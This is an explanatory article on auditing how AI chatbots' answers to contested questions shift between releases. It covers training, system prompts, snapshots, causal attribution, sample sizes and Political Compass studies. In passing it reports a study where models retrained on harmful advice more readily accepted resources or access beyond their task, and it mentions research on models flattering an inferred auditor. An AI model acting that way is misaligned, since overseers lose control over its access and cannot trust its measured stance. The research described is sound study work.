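# Auditing how AI models' answers on contested questions change between releases

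## How a chatbot's answer is made, and what a new release can change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that write text a fragment at a time using patterns from very large collections of writing. Their developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) replace these models every few months. A release is a model, or a new version of one, that a developer puts into service. Answers to questions about abortion, immigration, elections or disputed science can change between releases. Auditing these changes means putting the same questions to successive releases, recording how the answers differ and trying to find out why.

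Suppose a town councillor asks a chatbot in spring whether the town should keep adding fluoride to its drinking water. The chatbot answers yes, because fluoridation prevents tooth decay cheaply and health authorities consider it safe at the recommended dose. In autumn, after a new release, the councillor asks again in the same words. The chatbot now answers that it depends on what the town values. It adds that fluoridation appears to reduce decay, though by less than it did before fluoride toothpaste became common, and that some researchers worry about children's development at higher exposures.

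The councillor cannot tell why the answer changed. New studies may have come out and been included in the model's training data. The developer may have decided that its chatbot should stop taking sides in local politics. Or the new training data may just contain more pages by opponents of fluoridation, with no new findings in them.

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because of values, uncertain evidence or both. Fluoridation involves both, because people dispute how large the benefit is and whether a town may treat everyone's water. People disagree about abortion mostly because of values, and about the worth of a new dementia drug mostly because of uncertain evidence.

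### Four ways an answer can change

The two answers differ in stance, emphasis and hedging. Stance, the position an answer takes on the question (support, oppose or neutral), went from support to neutral. The emphasis shifted from low cost to toothpaste and child development. Emphasis can change even when stance doesn't; for example, both answers could have ended in yes, with the second spending most of its length on risks. Hedging, the amount of doubt an answer expresses, rose from "prevents" to "appears to reduce". A new release can also introduce a full or partial refusal, such as giving an overview instead of a one-word verdict.

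An auditor who records only one of these will miss the others. A questionnaire that forces a choice between "agree" and "disagree" measures stance but not emphasis. A count of answers that take no side groups refusals with neutral overviews, although the councillor learns the arguments only from an overview.

### What training puts into the model

A model starts with pretraining. The developer gathers text and has the model repeatedly predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the actual next token becomes more likely. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model's training data included more than 10 trillion tokens of text, web pages that a crawler collected between about March 2013 and May 2026,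 private datasets, and users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, subject to their settings. OpenAI collected some of the data as late as 6 August 2026, four weeks before the model went on the European market. What such a model learns about fluoride depends on which pages the crawler reached, how often each argument appears in them, and what the developer filtered out.

The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data runs to July 2025, but that the model's knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025. People go on writing about a study for years after it appears, so the training data has less about the last months before a cutoff. A fluoride trial from spring 2025 could be in that model's training data and still barely affect its answers.

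Some of the training text comes from older models. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate training data for GPT-6 Astra. A new model could therefore learn an older model's way of talking about fluoride, even if the text on the web has changed by then.

After pretraining, the model can continue any kind of text, whether a rant or a reference article. Post-training teaches it how to respond to requests. In one method, people or other models write good answers to sample requests, and the model trains to reproduce them. If the sample answers on politics all lay out two sides, the model will tend to do the same on political questions that the samples didn't cover.

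In another method, raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. In the standard version, the developer then trains a second model to predict those choices by giving each answer a score *s*. The predicted probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)), so if A scores one point higher, raters should choose it about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the chatbot's model to produce high-scoring answers. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical document that accompanies the release, Anthropic describes paid workers who do this kind of preference selection, and post-training aimed at the values in its published "Claude's constitution".

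A developer can put a policy into the raters' instructions or the sample answers. But the raters' own preferences also affect the model's answers, even if nobody intends them to. If raters slightly prefer confident answers to cautious ones, the model will hedge less on every topic, including fluoride.

### What surrounds the model in service

The councillor always uses the model through a serving configuration, which consists of the system prompt, search, routing, filters and settings that shape the answers.

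The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of the company's page of system prompts, contains three versions for one model, dated 24 July, 30 October and 9 November 2026. Under the July version, Claude should be cautious about sharing opinions on contested political topics and should end any persuasive text with the opposing case. In October Anthropic added rules on politicians, candidates and parties. If a user asks who a candidate is, Claude should describe the person's background, positions and record, and leave out critics' and supporters' arguments. If the user asks for a judgement, Claude should give the arguments in full and then, briefly, the strongest ones on the other side. In November Anthropic expanded a short passage on voting, under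 which Claude may name a candidate who fits the views a user has described but may not name a party or fill out a ballot. Someone who asked about the same candidate in September and in November could therefore have received answers with a different emphasis from the same model, with the same knowledge cutoff of May 2026.

The October rules also require Claude to state settled facts plainly and add "no verdict of its own on what is genuinely contested". The prompt doesn't list the contested questions, so the model has to classify fluoridation as settled or contested based on its training. A new release might classify it differently under identical instructions.

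System prompts change for many reasons. Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, compared the prompts of two successive releases, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and found a long new ban on reproducing lyrics. The ban appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic, and Willison doubts this was a coincidence. The published prompt is also incomplete. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1, its answers described further instructions, on search, memory and other tools, that Anthropic does not publish.

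Developers also use the system prompt to correct problems that remain after training. Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 did worse than earlier models in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic addressed this largely by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer site. A business that uses the same model through Anthropic's programming interface supplies its own prompt, so it does not get this correction. Anthropic again found that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the model's responses in the next version, Mythos 5.1. Testing the same model on claude.ai and through the programming interface can therefore give different results on the same day.

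Search lets a model answer from current pages, including those published after its training cutoff. The answer depends on which sources the search can reach. Since 24 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*, customers have been able to choose healthcare configurations of several existing models. These configurations search a dedicated index of medical sources, so gpt-6-astra and gpt-6-astra-healthcare could draw on different documents to answer the fluoride question.

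Filters screen messages for dangerous content, and a router decides which model handles a message. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters blocked some prompts and sent others to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers could not readily tell which of the two had answered. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%. Anthropic says that in ordinary use fewer than 5% of sessions trigger these safeguards on average. The safeguards cover areas such as cybersecurity and biology, so they might block or reroute a question about whether laboratories should be allowed to make viruses more dangerous for research, but they should not affect a question about fluoride.

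Finally, answers vary by chance. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the service draws one token according to those probabilities. Suppose the spring release opens its fluoride answer with "Yes" 55% of the time and with something noncommittal otherwise. Two people who ask that release the same question will get different openings about half the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495), even though nothing has changed.

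A release with a new major number usually involves both new pretraining and new post-training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is not a modification of an earlier model. Smaller releases may leave the training-data cutoff unchanged. Willison gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Fable 5.1, and Anthropic apparently lists the same month for Fable 5.2. Developers change the post-training in nearly every release. They also revise the system prompt, search index, router and filters, both at releases and between them.

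### Snapshots and product names

To compare two releases, an auditor has to know which model answered, and the model name in the request does not always identify it. A snapshot is a version of a model that the developer says will not change. Its identifier often contains a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The shorter name claude-sonnet-4-5 is a pointer to the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company dropped the dates with its 4.6 generation, so claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like a pointer but is a snapshot. The list of snapshots on OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* contains only one identifier, the undated gpt-6-astra.

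Other names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI's chat-latest refers to the newest model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI updated it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If a researcher asked chat-latest the fluoride question in July and again in December, OpenAI would have updated it three times in between. Google switches its "latest" names to a new model at every release, with two weeks' notice by email, and promises only that its stable models "usually don't change". Even a numbered name can be redirected to a different model. Since 8 October 2026 Google has sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash, which it had released eight weeks earlier, to gemini-3.8-flash. A researcher whose script kept requesting 3.7 might see the answers change abruptly that day and look for the cause in 3.7, when the answers were coming from 3.8.

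Snapshots also expire. A customer's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Clarification needed*, quotes a notice that the dated GPT-5 snapshots will shut down on 10 December 2026. From then on, customers will not be able to ask them new questions through the interface, so an auditor who wants a baseline must collect it before then.

While a snapshot is available, the developer promises to keep only part of the system fixed. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed but may update the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic around them. These updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour, and the company says they are the most likely explanation when a stable model starts to act differently. Three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how they encoded images. It kept the models' names the same and advised customers who send images to rerun their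 evaluations.

### The candidate causes

The councillor's suspicions correspond to three possible causes. One is new data, meaning that the later model trained on different text, with more recent pages, other sources or a different mix. Another is policy tuning, in which a developer uses post-training or instructions to set how a model handles a kind of question. Anthropic's October rules on candidates are an example that anyone can read, but if the same rules were built into post-training, there might be no public text of them.

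An evidence update is a change in an answer that follows a change in the publicly available evidence on the question. New data and policy tuning are mechanisms, whereas calling a change an evidence update is a judgment that it was warranted. New findings normally reach the model through new data or search. A system prompt can also include recent news, such as the notice in Opus 5's prompt about export controls that the US government imposed after the model's cutoff. The same change can come from new data and be an evidence update, as when a large trial is published, enters the training text, and moves the answer toward its result. But if the later crawl took in many campaign pages from towns that were voting on fluoride, with no new measurements in them, the answer might move just as far by the same mechanism without the change being warranted.

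Tracing a change to new data therefore doesn't show that the change was justified. Someone also has to examine the evidence itself and establish when it changed. The two mechanisms can also mask each other. If a model has learned the trial's results but its instructions forbid a verdict, its stance stays neutral and only its emphasis reveals the update. When a dispute is purely about values, the idea of an evidence update hardly applies, but the arguments people publish may still shift from year to year, and the training text may shift with them.

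Other causes can make it harder to explain why an answer changed. A larger model tends to retain more of the rare material in its training data, so it may report a minority view that a smaller model trained on the same text would miss. A new architecture, the internal design of the network, can alter what a model learns from a given text. Unrelated training also has side effects. A developer who trains for shorter answers may unintentionally strip the caveats from answers on public health. The worse responses on self-harm in Mythos 5 were presumably also an unintended side effect, since no developer would aim for them.

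Serving changes can have similar side effects. In the October prompt for Opus 5, Anthropic also instructed Claude to prefer short, direct sentences and to avoid stock phrases such as "honest caveat". This style rule could lower an auditor's count of hedges on every contested question at once. Attribution means showing which of these causes changed the answers, and by how much, which requires holding some causes fixed while varying others.

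## What would have to be held fixed to find the cause of a changed answer

Suppose an auditor puts the councillor's fluoride question to a release many times and counts the share of answers that support fluoridation. Write that share as S(data, tuning, serving configuration), where tuning means the post-training. Comparing two releases gives a single difference:

S(new data, new tuning, new configuration) − S(old data, old tuning, old configuration)

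The training data, tuning and configuration may all have changed between releases, and an auditor can't tell from the overall change in answers how much each contributed. To isolate the effect of the data, the auditor would need a model with the new data but the old tuning and configuration.

### A worked example

If we hold the serving configuration fixed for now, four combinations of data and tuning remain. The shares of supportive answers in the table are invented.

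| | Old tuning | New tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60% (old release) | 52% |
| New data | 58% | 48% (new release) |

Support fell by 12 points between the releases, and this drop can be divided between the data and the tuning in two ways, depending on which changes first. If the data changes first, support goes from 60% to 58%, and the new tuning then takes it to 48%, so the data effect is −2 points and the tuning effect is −10. If the tuning changes first, support goes from 60% to 52%, and the new data then takes it to 48%, so the tuning effect is −8 points and the data effect is −4.

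They differ because the two changes interact. The new data lowers support more in a model with the new tuning than in one with the old tuning. This could happen if the old tuning favoured a short verdict in line with the health authorities, while the new tuning favours a list of arguments, so that new objections in the training text appear in the answer.

Averaging the two orders gives a single pair of figures, −3 for the data and −9 for the tuning. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes* (2022) shows that with two causes, the calculation takes two observed values and two counterfactual ones (here 58% and 52%). An auditor could instead report the interaction separately, with −2 for the data, −8 for the tuning and −2 for the combination. *Decomposition scheme matters more than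 you may think* (2021) supports this with the example of instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. It would be arbitrary to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went into the cup last.

The order can reverse the sign of an effect. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) studies a standard method for splitting a gap between two groups into a part due to the groups' characteristics and a remainder. Among intensive-care patients with a moderately raised heart rate, mortality was 3.5 percentage points higher for men than for women. Differences in the patients' condition at admission added 2.1 points to men's mortality when women were the reference group, but subtracted 0.7 points when men were, although the second figure could be noise. Across 139 subsets of the data, switching the reference group reversed the sign in 27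 with the simple linear version of the method and in 76 with a version using a transformer model. Only 2 and 19 of these reversals, respectively, were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Quintero and colleagues recommend reporting both directions, because averaging two figures with opposite signs hides the difference between them. If new data with old tuning had given 63% in the fluoride example instead of 58%, the new data would have added 3 points before the tuning change and subtracted 4 after it. A reader who saw only the average, −0.5, would think the data hardly mattered.

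For releases, the choice of order depends on the question. Comparing 58% with 48% shows whether the new release would still support fluoridation if the developer had left the tuning alone. Comparing 52% with 48% shows whether the new text made a difference under the new policy. There is also some reason to prefer the order in which developers work, with pretraining first, then tuning, then serving. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) describes this approach, which sets earlier stages to their new state and leaves later ones in their old state. It needs far fewer combinations than the Shapley value. With three causes, the Shapley value requires all eight combinations, while following the production order requires only two besides the releases themselves.

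Real interactions can be much larger than two points. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, retrained a small open model on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful, and then offered the model more resources or access than its task needed. With reasoning switched on, the model declined these offers about 1 point less often than a copy trained only on correct advice, a difference within the noise. With reasoning switched off, it declined them 30 points less often. The effect of the training change therefore depended almost entirely on a serving setting.

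### The cells outsiders cannot see

An outsider can measure only the 60% and the 48%. For an outsider to measure the 58%, the developer would have to apply its old tuning to the newly pretrained model and make the result available. The 52% would require the old pretrained model with the new tuning. Developers do not offer these hybrids to customers and may never build them. Even for the developer, "the old tuning" is ambiguous. If raters compared the old model's answers, the developer must either reuse those comparisons or have raters compare the new model's answers, and the two choices could produce different models. Researchers can fill in the missing cells for smaller models they train themselves, but not for the releases the councillor used.

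Outsiders have more control over the serving configuration. Anthropic publishes dated system prompts for Claude Opus 5, so an auditor can run one snapshot through the API with the July prompt and again with the October prompt. The weights are the same in both runs, so the difference in answers is the effect of the change in published instructions. That effect may be different on claude.ai, where unpublished instructions also apply.

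Auditors can't control all of a model's configuration. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, left the system prompt empty and found that GPT-5.1 still received the current date from OpenAI's servers. Over one week in December 2025, the model's accuracy on fixed multiple-choice tests varied by up to 4%, although repeating a test on the same day gave identical scores. Asking both releases on the same day doesn't remove the problem, because a date can affect them differently. In nine open models, a given date moved two models' scores in the same direction only 51% of the time, about as often as chance. Spreading the questions over several weeks should average out much of the effect. These tests had right answers, so the effect on a model's stance on contested questions could be larger or smaller.

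Providers also change their services without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. At Fireworks, a company that hosts other developers' models, the checks detected about two changes a year per service. The checks track the probabilities a model assigns to its next token, so they can show that something changed but not which component.

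### Substitutes and what they assume

Like auditors, epidemiologists can rarely run the experiment they want, so they use negative controls. According to *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, a negative control outcome is one that the treatment cannot plausibly affect, so any apparent effect on it must come from bias. The equivalent in an audit is a control question whose answer should not change if the suspected cause is the right one. To test whether new fluoride research changed the answer, the auditor could also ask the model whether towns should ban private fireworks, assuming that no new findings on fireworks have appeared. If support for fluoridation falls by 12 points and support for the ban by 9, a general cause such as a new policy on local politics probably explains most of the drop, leaving 3 points that are specific to fluoride.

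This subtraction assumes that the general cause moved both answers equally. If the developer wrote a special rule for health topics, its effect would be counted in the remaining 3 points and mistaken for the effect of new data. A control that starts at 95% support also has less room to rise than one at 60%. The control must also be open to the same hidden influences as the contested question. The answer to "What is the capital of France?" won't change whatever the developer does to political answers, so its stability is no evidence that the developer left them alone. *Negative controls and how to use them* advises researchers to list the likely biases and their expected direction beforehand. Even then, as *Negative controls* warns, a control can stay the same because two biases cancel. Researchers who questioned models repeatedly during the 2024 US election season also included control questions.

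The auditor can also run the old release with search switched on. If it then gives roughly the new release's answer, currently available pages are enough to produce the change without any new tuning. The auditor has to check that a search took place, because gpt-6-astra may answer without searching when given the tool described in OpenAI's *Web search*. The response records each search and can list every page consulted, and the auditor can restrict the search to as many as 100 chosen domains. Older search products were less suited to this test. OpenAI's *GPT-4o Search Preview* describes "a specialized model trained to understand and execute web search queries", so that model's answers could differ from those of ordinary GPT-4o because of tuning as well as search.

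The comparison also assumes that text in a model's context affects its answers in the same way as text in its training data. Kaplan's results cast doubt on this. Training on 6,000 harmful medical answers made the model decline extra resources 12 points less often, even with reasoning on, but putting 100 harmful exchanges from the same collection into the conversation had little or no effect. The two tests used very different amounts of text, but a search result is also much smaller than a training set.

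Occasionally two releases share a base model, meaning the model after pretraining. According to DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026), the version of V4-Flash released on 31 July 2026 has the same architecture and size as the preview and "was only re-post-trained". If the two give different answers about fluoride, the pretraining data is not the reason. The cause could still be a policy, a side effect, or new facts in the post-training examples. DeepSeek kept the same model name in its interface, so an auditor had to collect the preview's answers before the switch.

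Few developers say so explicitly whether two releases share a base model, and version numbers are a poor guide. DeepSeek-V3.1 sounds like a minor revision of V3, but DeepSeek trained its base on another 840 billion tokens. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that OpenAI built the releases in between on older bases, but doesn't identify which releases shared one.

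Where a developer publishes the base model, an auditor can compare it with the finished one. Such comparisons have given conflicting results. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, asked seven pairs of models which of two countries had acted more justifiably in a dispute. Six of the base models were nearly neutral, and clear preferences appeared only after post-training. The researchers set the seventh aside because they could not verify that its "base" had received only pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that the base version of the open model Olmo 3 already leaned the same way as the finished versions, and that training on example answers strengthened the lean on five of eight policy issues. Neither result can replace missing data on how post-training changed between two releases, because both concern the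 whole effect of post-training on one base.

Finally, an auditor can compare developers. If answers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all move against fluoridation at about the same time, one company's decision is an unlikely cause, and new evidence becomes more plausible. This assumes that the companies do not make similar decisions. In Bladon and Bent's experiment, post-training moved the models of all three Western developers (Meta, Google and Mistral) against China, cutting the odds that a model would side with China by a factor of about two to eight. The figure for Mistral is unreliable because its model seldom chose either of the two permitted answers, but the other two show that post-training at separate companies can move answers in the same direction without new evidence.

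The timing of a change helps identify its cause. New findings reach a model's weights only through further training, so a new study should start to affect each developer's models with the first release whose training data covers it, and those releases rarely coincide. If several models' answers change on the same date without a new release, the cause must be search or another part of the serving configuration.

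### How many answers it takes

All these comparisons assume that the auditor can tell a real change from chance. *evalci* (2026), the documentation of a statistics library, points out that one model tested twice can differ from itself by more than the reported gap between two models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions a comparison needs. For independent answers it reduces to

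n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (v_old + v_new) / δ²

where n is the number of answers from each release and δ is the change to detect. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The variance v of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p), or 0.25 when half the answers are supportive. For a change of five points, n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025, or about 1,570 answers per release.

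Halving the size of a change quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it. Detecting the 12-point drop in the worked example would require about 270 answers per release. Detecting the 2-point data effect would require about 9,800 in each cell, even if the developer gave access to the missing cells.

Asking the fluoride question 1,570 times in the same words does not meet the requirement, unless the auditor cares only about that wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes between noise from generating different answers to the same question and noise from the choice of questions. Repetition reduces only the first. If the wording mentions children, for example, the model may answer cautiously every time, and the auditor would learn almost nothing more from the thousandth repetition about how it answers questions on fluoridation in general.

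In Miller's worked example with 198 questions, the smallest reliably detectable difference is 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model, and 7.5 points with ten. By the same formula, even unlimited repetition would not bring it below about 6.6 points, because individual questions shift by different amounts. Detecting a five-point difference would require about 350 different questions.

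Related questions cause the same problem. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. Kaplan had another model write six paraphrases of each question and treated each set of six as one observation, because the answers to them are correlated. The smallest drift that Kaplan's design could reliably detect was 2.8 standard errors. With 30 sets, this was about 3 points for a model that answered the same way 95% of the time, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models with more varied answers.

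Auditors can measure changes more precisely by asking both releases the same questions and analysing the change on each one. When Wang compared only the overall scores of two models on a coding test with 164 problems, the scores had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging repeated answers reduced this to between 2 and 4 points. The gain depends on the same questions being easy or hard for both models, and it might be smaller for contested questions.

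Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of answers, to zero. At zero the model always produces its most probable next token. If the answer is a single "yes" or "no" and the probability of "yes" falls from 60% to 52%, the auditor records 100% "yes" both times. If the probability then falls to 48%, the recorded figure drops from 100% to 0%.

Testing an unchanged release against itself also helps. Kaplan did this for 40 model set-ups and found an apparently significant difference in two, the number expected by chance at the 5% level. Readings of one unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a smaller difference between releases could come from the server, and asking more questions on a single server would not reveal this. Kaplan also used the same AI judge to score both versions in each comparison, so that any consistent bias in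 the judge would cancel out. An auditor who upgrades the judge between releases has to rescore the old answers with the new judge.

### Why many topics produce false shifts

An auditor who tests fluoridation alone at the 5% level has a one-in-twenty chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed. With 20 independent topics, the chance of at least one false report is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. With 100 topics, the auditor should expect about five false reports. A headline about the topic whose answers changed most will therefore often describe noise.

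The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of topics. With 20 topics, the threshold for each result becomes 0.25%, and detecting a five-point change takes about 2,990 independent answers per topic from each release instead of 1,570. Averaging all the topics into one score would avoid the correction, but it can hide real changes. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the overall score across seven kinds of behaviour did not change, although some individual scores did.

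Another safeguard is to search for changes in one set of questions and confirm them in another. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) describes a system that splits its prompts this way, so that a pattern found by luck in the first half has to appear again in the second. Fresh questions also give a more accurate estimate of an effect's size, since the topics that stand out at first tend to be ones where chance exaggerated the change. In Kaplan's preliminary run, one kind of behaviour dropped by about 18 points, but when Kaplan retested it with newly written questions, the drop was 12.

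## The same questionnaire given to successive versions

Researchers who compare the politics of successive models usually give each one the same questionnaire. The most widely used is the Political Compass Test, a public online quiz with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents must choose strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, with no neutral option. The website converts the answers into two scores from −10 to 10, an economic score that runs from left-wing to right-wing and a social score that runs from libertarian to authoritarian.

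An auditor can give the questionnaire to two versions in minutes and subtract one version's pair of scores from the other's. The difference combines the effects of changes in data, tuning and serving configuration, and a score can change even when the model still takes the same side.

### Versions of ChatGPT from 2023 to 2026

The earliest comparisons were between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released in November 2022 and March 2023. Their scores are now of historical interest, but researchers still use the same methods on newer models.

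In *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024) gave the quiz 100 times to one snapshot of each model. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis, and GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.74. Each model's scores varied little from run to run, so chance does not explain the gap. When one run from each model was paired at random, GPT-4's economic score was further right about 91% of the time. Weber and colleagues still called the difference negligible because both models remained well inside the libertarian-left quarter of the chart.

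Liu, Panwang and Gu (2025), in *"Turning right"?*, compared older and newer versions of GPT-3.5 and of GPT-4. They gave the quiz to each model more than 3,000 times, according to Desmarais in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. Hedrih (2025), in *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*, writes that they used three accounts at default settings and kept earlier answers from influencing later ones. Every version scored on the libertarian left, but the newer ones scored further right. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* adds that the shift was statistically significant on both axes and larger in GPT-3.5 than in GPT-4. None of these reports gives the size of the shift. With thousands of runs, even a tenth of a point would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that a user would notice a difference.

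Liu, Panwang and Gu suggest that the shifts could come from different training data, adjusted moderation filters, unintended side effects of training, or adaptation to users. They note that GPT-3.5 had more users than GPT-4 and also shifted more. But a snapshot's weights are fixed, so conversations with users could have caused a shift only if OpenAI trained a later version on them. The two model lines also differed in many ways besides their number of users. Hedrih quotes the researchers as saying that the shifts "were not directly linked to changes in training datasets". It is hard to see how they could know this, because OpenAI does not disclose which data it used in each training run.

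Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, developed a procedure for such comparisons. The auditor specifies each model by its dated identifier, asks for its position using several wordings of the question, and tests statistically for drift between versions. They applied the procedure to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, and concluded from 4,000 answers that the newer models leaned less to the left.

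### The same models in English, Spanish and French

If a model's politics have changed, the change should appear in whichever language the auditor uses. In *Same Model, Different Politics?* (2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass in January 2026, and added French as a check. In English, GPT-5.2 scored −3.65 on the economic scale, further left than both GPT-3.5 (−2.77) and GPT-4o (−1.86). This is the opposite of what Aksoy and colleagues found.

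The table gives the change in score from each model to the next, calculated from the averages and language shifts that Levy Yeyati and colleagues report.

| Change in score | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | +0.90 | −0.43 | −2.01 |
| Economic, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | −1.79 | −1.19 | −1.22 |
| Social, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | −0.42 | −0.66 | −3.84 |
| Social, GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 | −0.63 | −0.87 | −0.45 |

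Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, the economic score moved right in English, slightly left in Spanish and two points left in French. The direction an auditor found would therefore have depended on the language used. The other changes, including the leftward move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and the drift toward libertarian answers, have the same direction in all three languages, although their sizes vary.

Much of the instability comes from GPT-3.5. Switching from English to Spanish moved its economic score 1.05 points to the right, 88% of the average distance between the three models in English. The same switch moved GPT-4o 0.28 points to the left. It moved GPT-5.2 0.32 points to the right, but the uncertainty range included zero. Levy Yeyati and colleagues estimated these ranges by bootstrapping. They drew statements at random from the quiz, allowing repeats, and recalculated the shift, repeating this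 2,000 times to see how much the shift depended on the particular statements. It could depend on very few, since one statement alone moved GPT-5.2's economic score by 0.36 points, more than the net shift of 0.32.

Some of the language effect may come from the translations, which could make a statement milder or stronger. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cannot separate this from differences in the models. Either way, the translation affects each model differently and so affects an auditor's comparison. *AI Bias*, which uses a different statistical model, also reports that the language of the question often changed a model's measured position more than the choice of model did.

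The averages in this study also depend on role-play. Levy Yeyati and colleagues had each model answer in six roles, one neutral and five from Argentine politics, ranging from the left-wing Kirchnerists to the libertarians around President Javier Milei, and then averaged the scores. In English, the standard deviation of the economic score between roles was about 3.2 points for GPT-3.5, 7.4 for GPT-4o and 5.4 for GPT-5.2. GPT-4o's answers varied most between roles, so its average depends heavily on how far right it scored in the right-wing roles.

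Weber and colleagues had already found that newer models were better at playing such roles. When told to answer as an authoritarian leftist, GPT-3.5 still scored on the libertarian side of the social axis, at −2.95, while GPT-4 scored +2.21. An average over roles can therefore change between versions because the newer model is better at acting, even if the models' answers without a role stay the same.

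This may be one reason the two studies disagree about GPT-5.2. Another may be the choice of snapshots. Aksoy and colleagues used dated identifiers, whereas Levy Yeyati and colleagues requested gpt-3.5-turbo and gpt-4o, names that do not show which snapshot answered.

### Milder answers that look like moderation

Two respondents can take the same side on every statement and still get different scores, because "strongly disagree" counts for more than "disagree". Weber and colleagues found that, across all their runs, including those with assigned roles, GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options 31% of the time and GPT-4 only 3%, but both models chose one of the two "agree" options 37% of the time.

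The scoring weights show how much this could matter. Levy Yeyati and colleagues reprint a set that Motoki and colleagues published for the quiz. Each answer adds a number to a sum, and a simple formula converts the sum into a score:

economic score = (sum of economic weights) / 8 + 0.38

social score = (sum of social weights) / 19.5 + 2.41

On one economic statement, for example, "strongly disagree" adds −10, "disagree" −8, "agree" 0 and "strongly agree" 1. A respondent who takes the left-wing side of all 18 economic statements scores −10.0 with the "strongly" options but only −6.0 with the plain ones. On the social axis, the corresponding scores for a consistent libertarian are −10.0 and −5.5. A model that never answers "strongly" can therefore score no further left than −6.0 and no more libertarian than −5.5. GPT-4's scores of −5.40 and −4.74 were close to those limits.

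If a model always took the left-libertarian side and its share of "strongly" answers fell from 31% to 3%, evenly across the statements, its economic score would rise by 0.28 × 4.0, or about 1.1 points, and its social score by 0.28 × 4.5, or about 1.3. The actual differences between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 1.2 and 1.3. Milder answers could therefore account for nearly all of the apparent move toward the centre.

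This calculation shows only what is possible, because the real models did not always take the left-libertarian side and the runs without a role may have had different shares of "strongly" answers. An auditor with the individual answers could find out what changed by rescoring every "strongly agree" as "agree" and every "strongly disagree" as "disagree". If the gap between versions then disappeared, the newer model would have changed only how strongly it expressed its positions. Such a change could easily be a side effect of post-training.

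A general tendency to agree or disagree also affects the score. By the same weights, a respondent who agrees with every statement scores +2.4 on the social axis, and one who disagrees with every statement scores −2.4, because the quiz contains more right-wing statements than left-wing ones. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) counted 36 right-wing and 20 left-wing statements overall, with 25 right-wing and 10 left-wing on the social axis. A new release that is more inclined to reject sweeping statements of any kind would seem to have become more libertarian.

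### Models that decline to choose

Many chatbots do not pick an option on a questionnaire unless the prompt requires them to. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test, and found that 10 had used prompts that forced a choice. When they removed that requirement, two versions of GPT-3.5 and two of GPT-4 together chose an option only once in 248 responses. In a sample of 100 such non-answers from ten models, 95 stated that the model could not express an opinion, 63 presented arguments for both sides and 22 argued for one side (the categories overlap).

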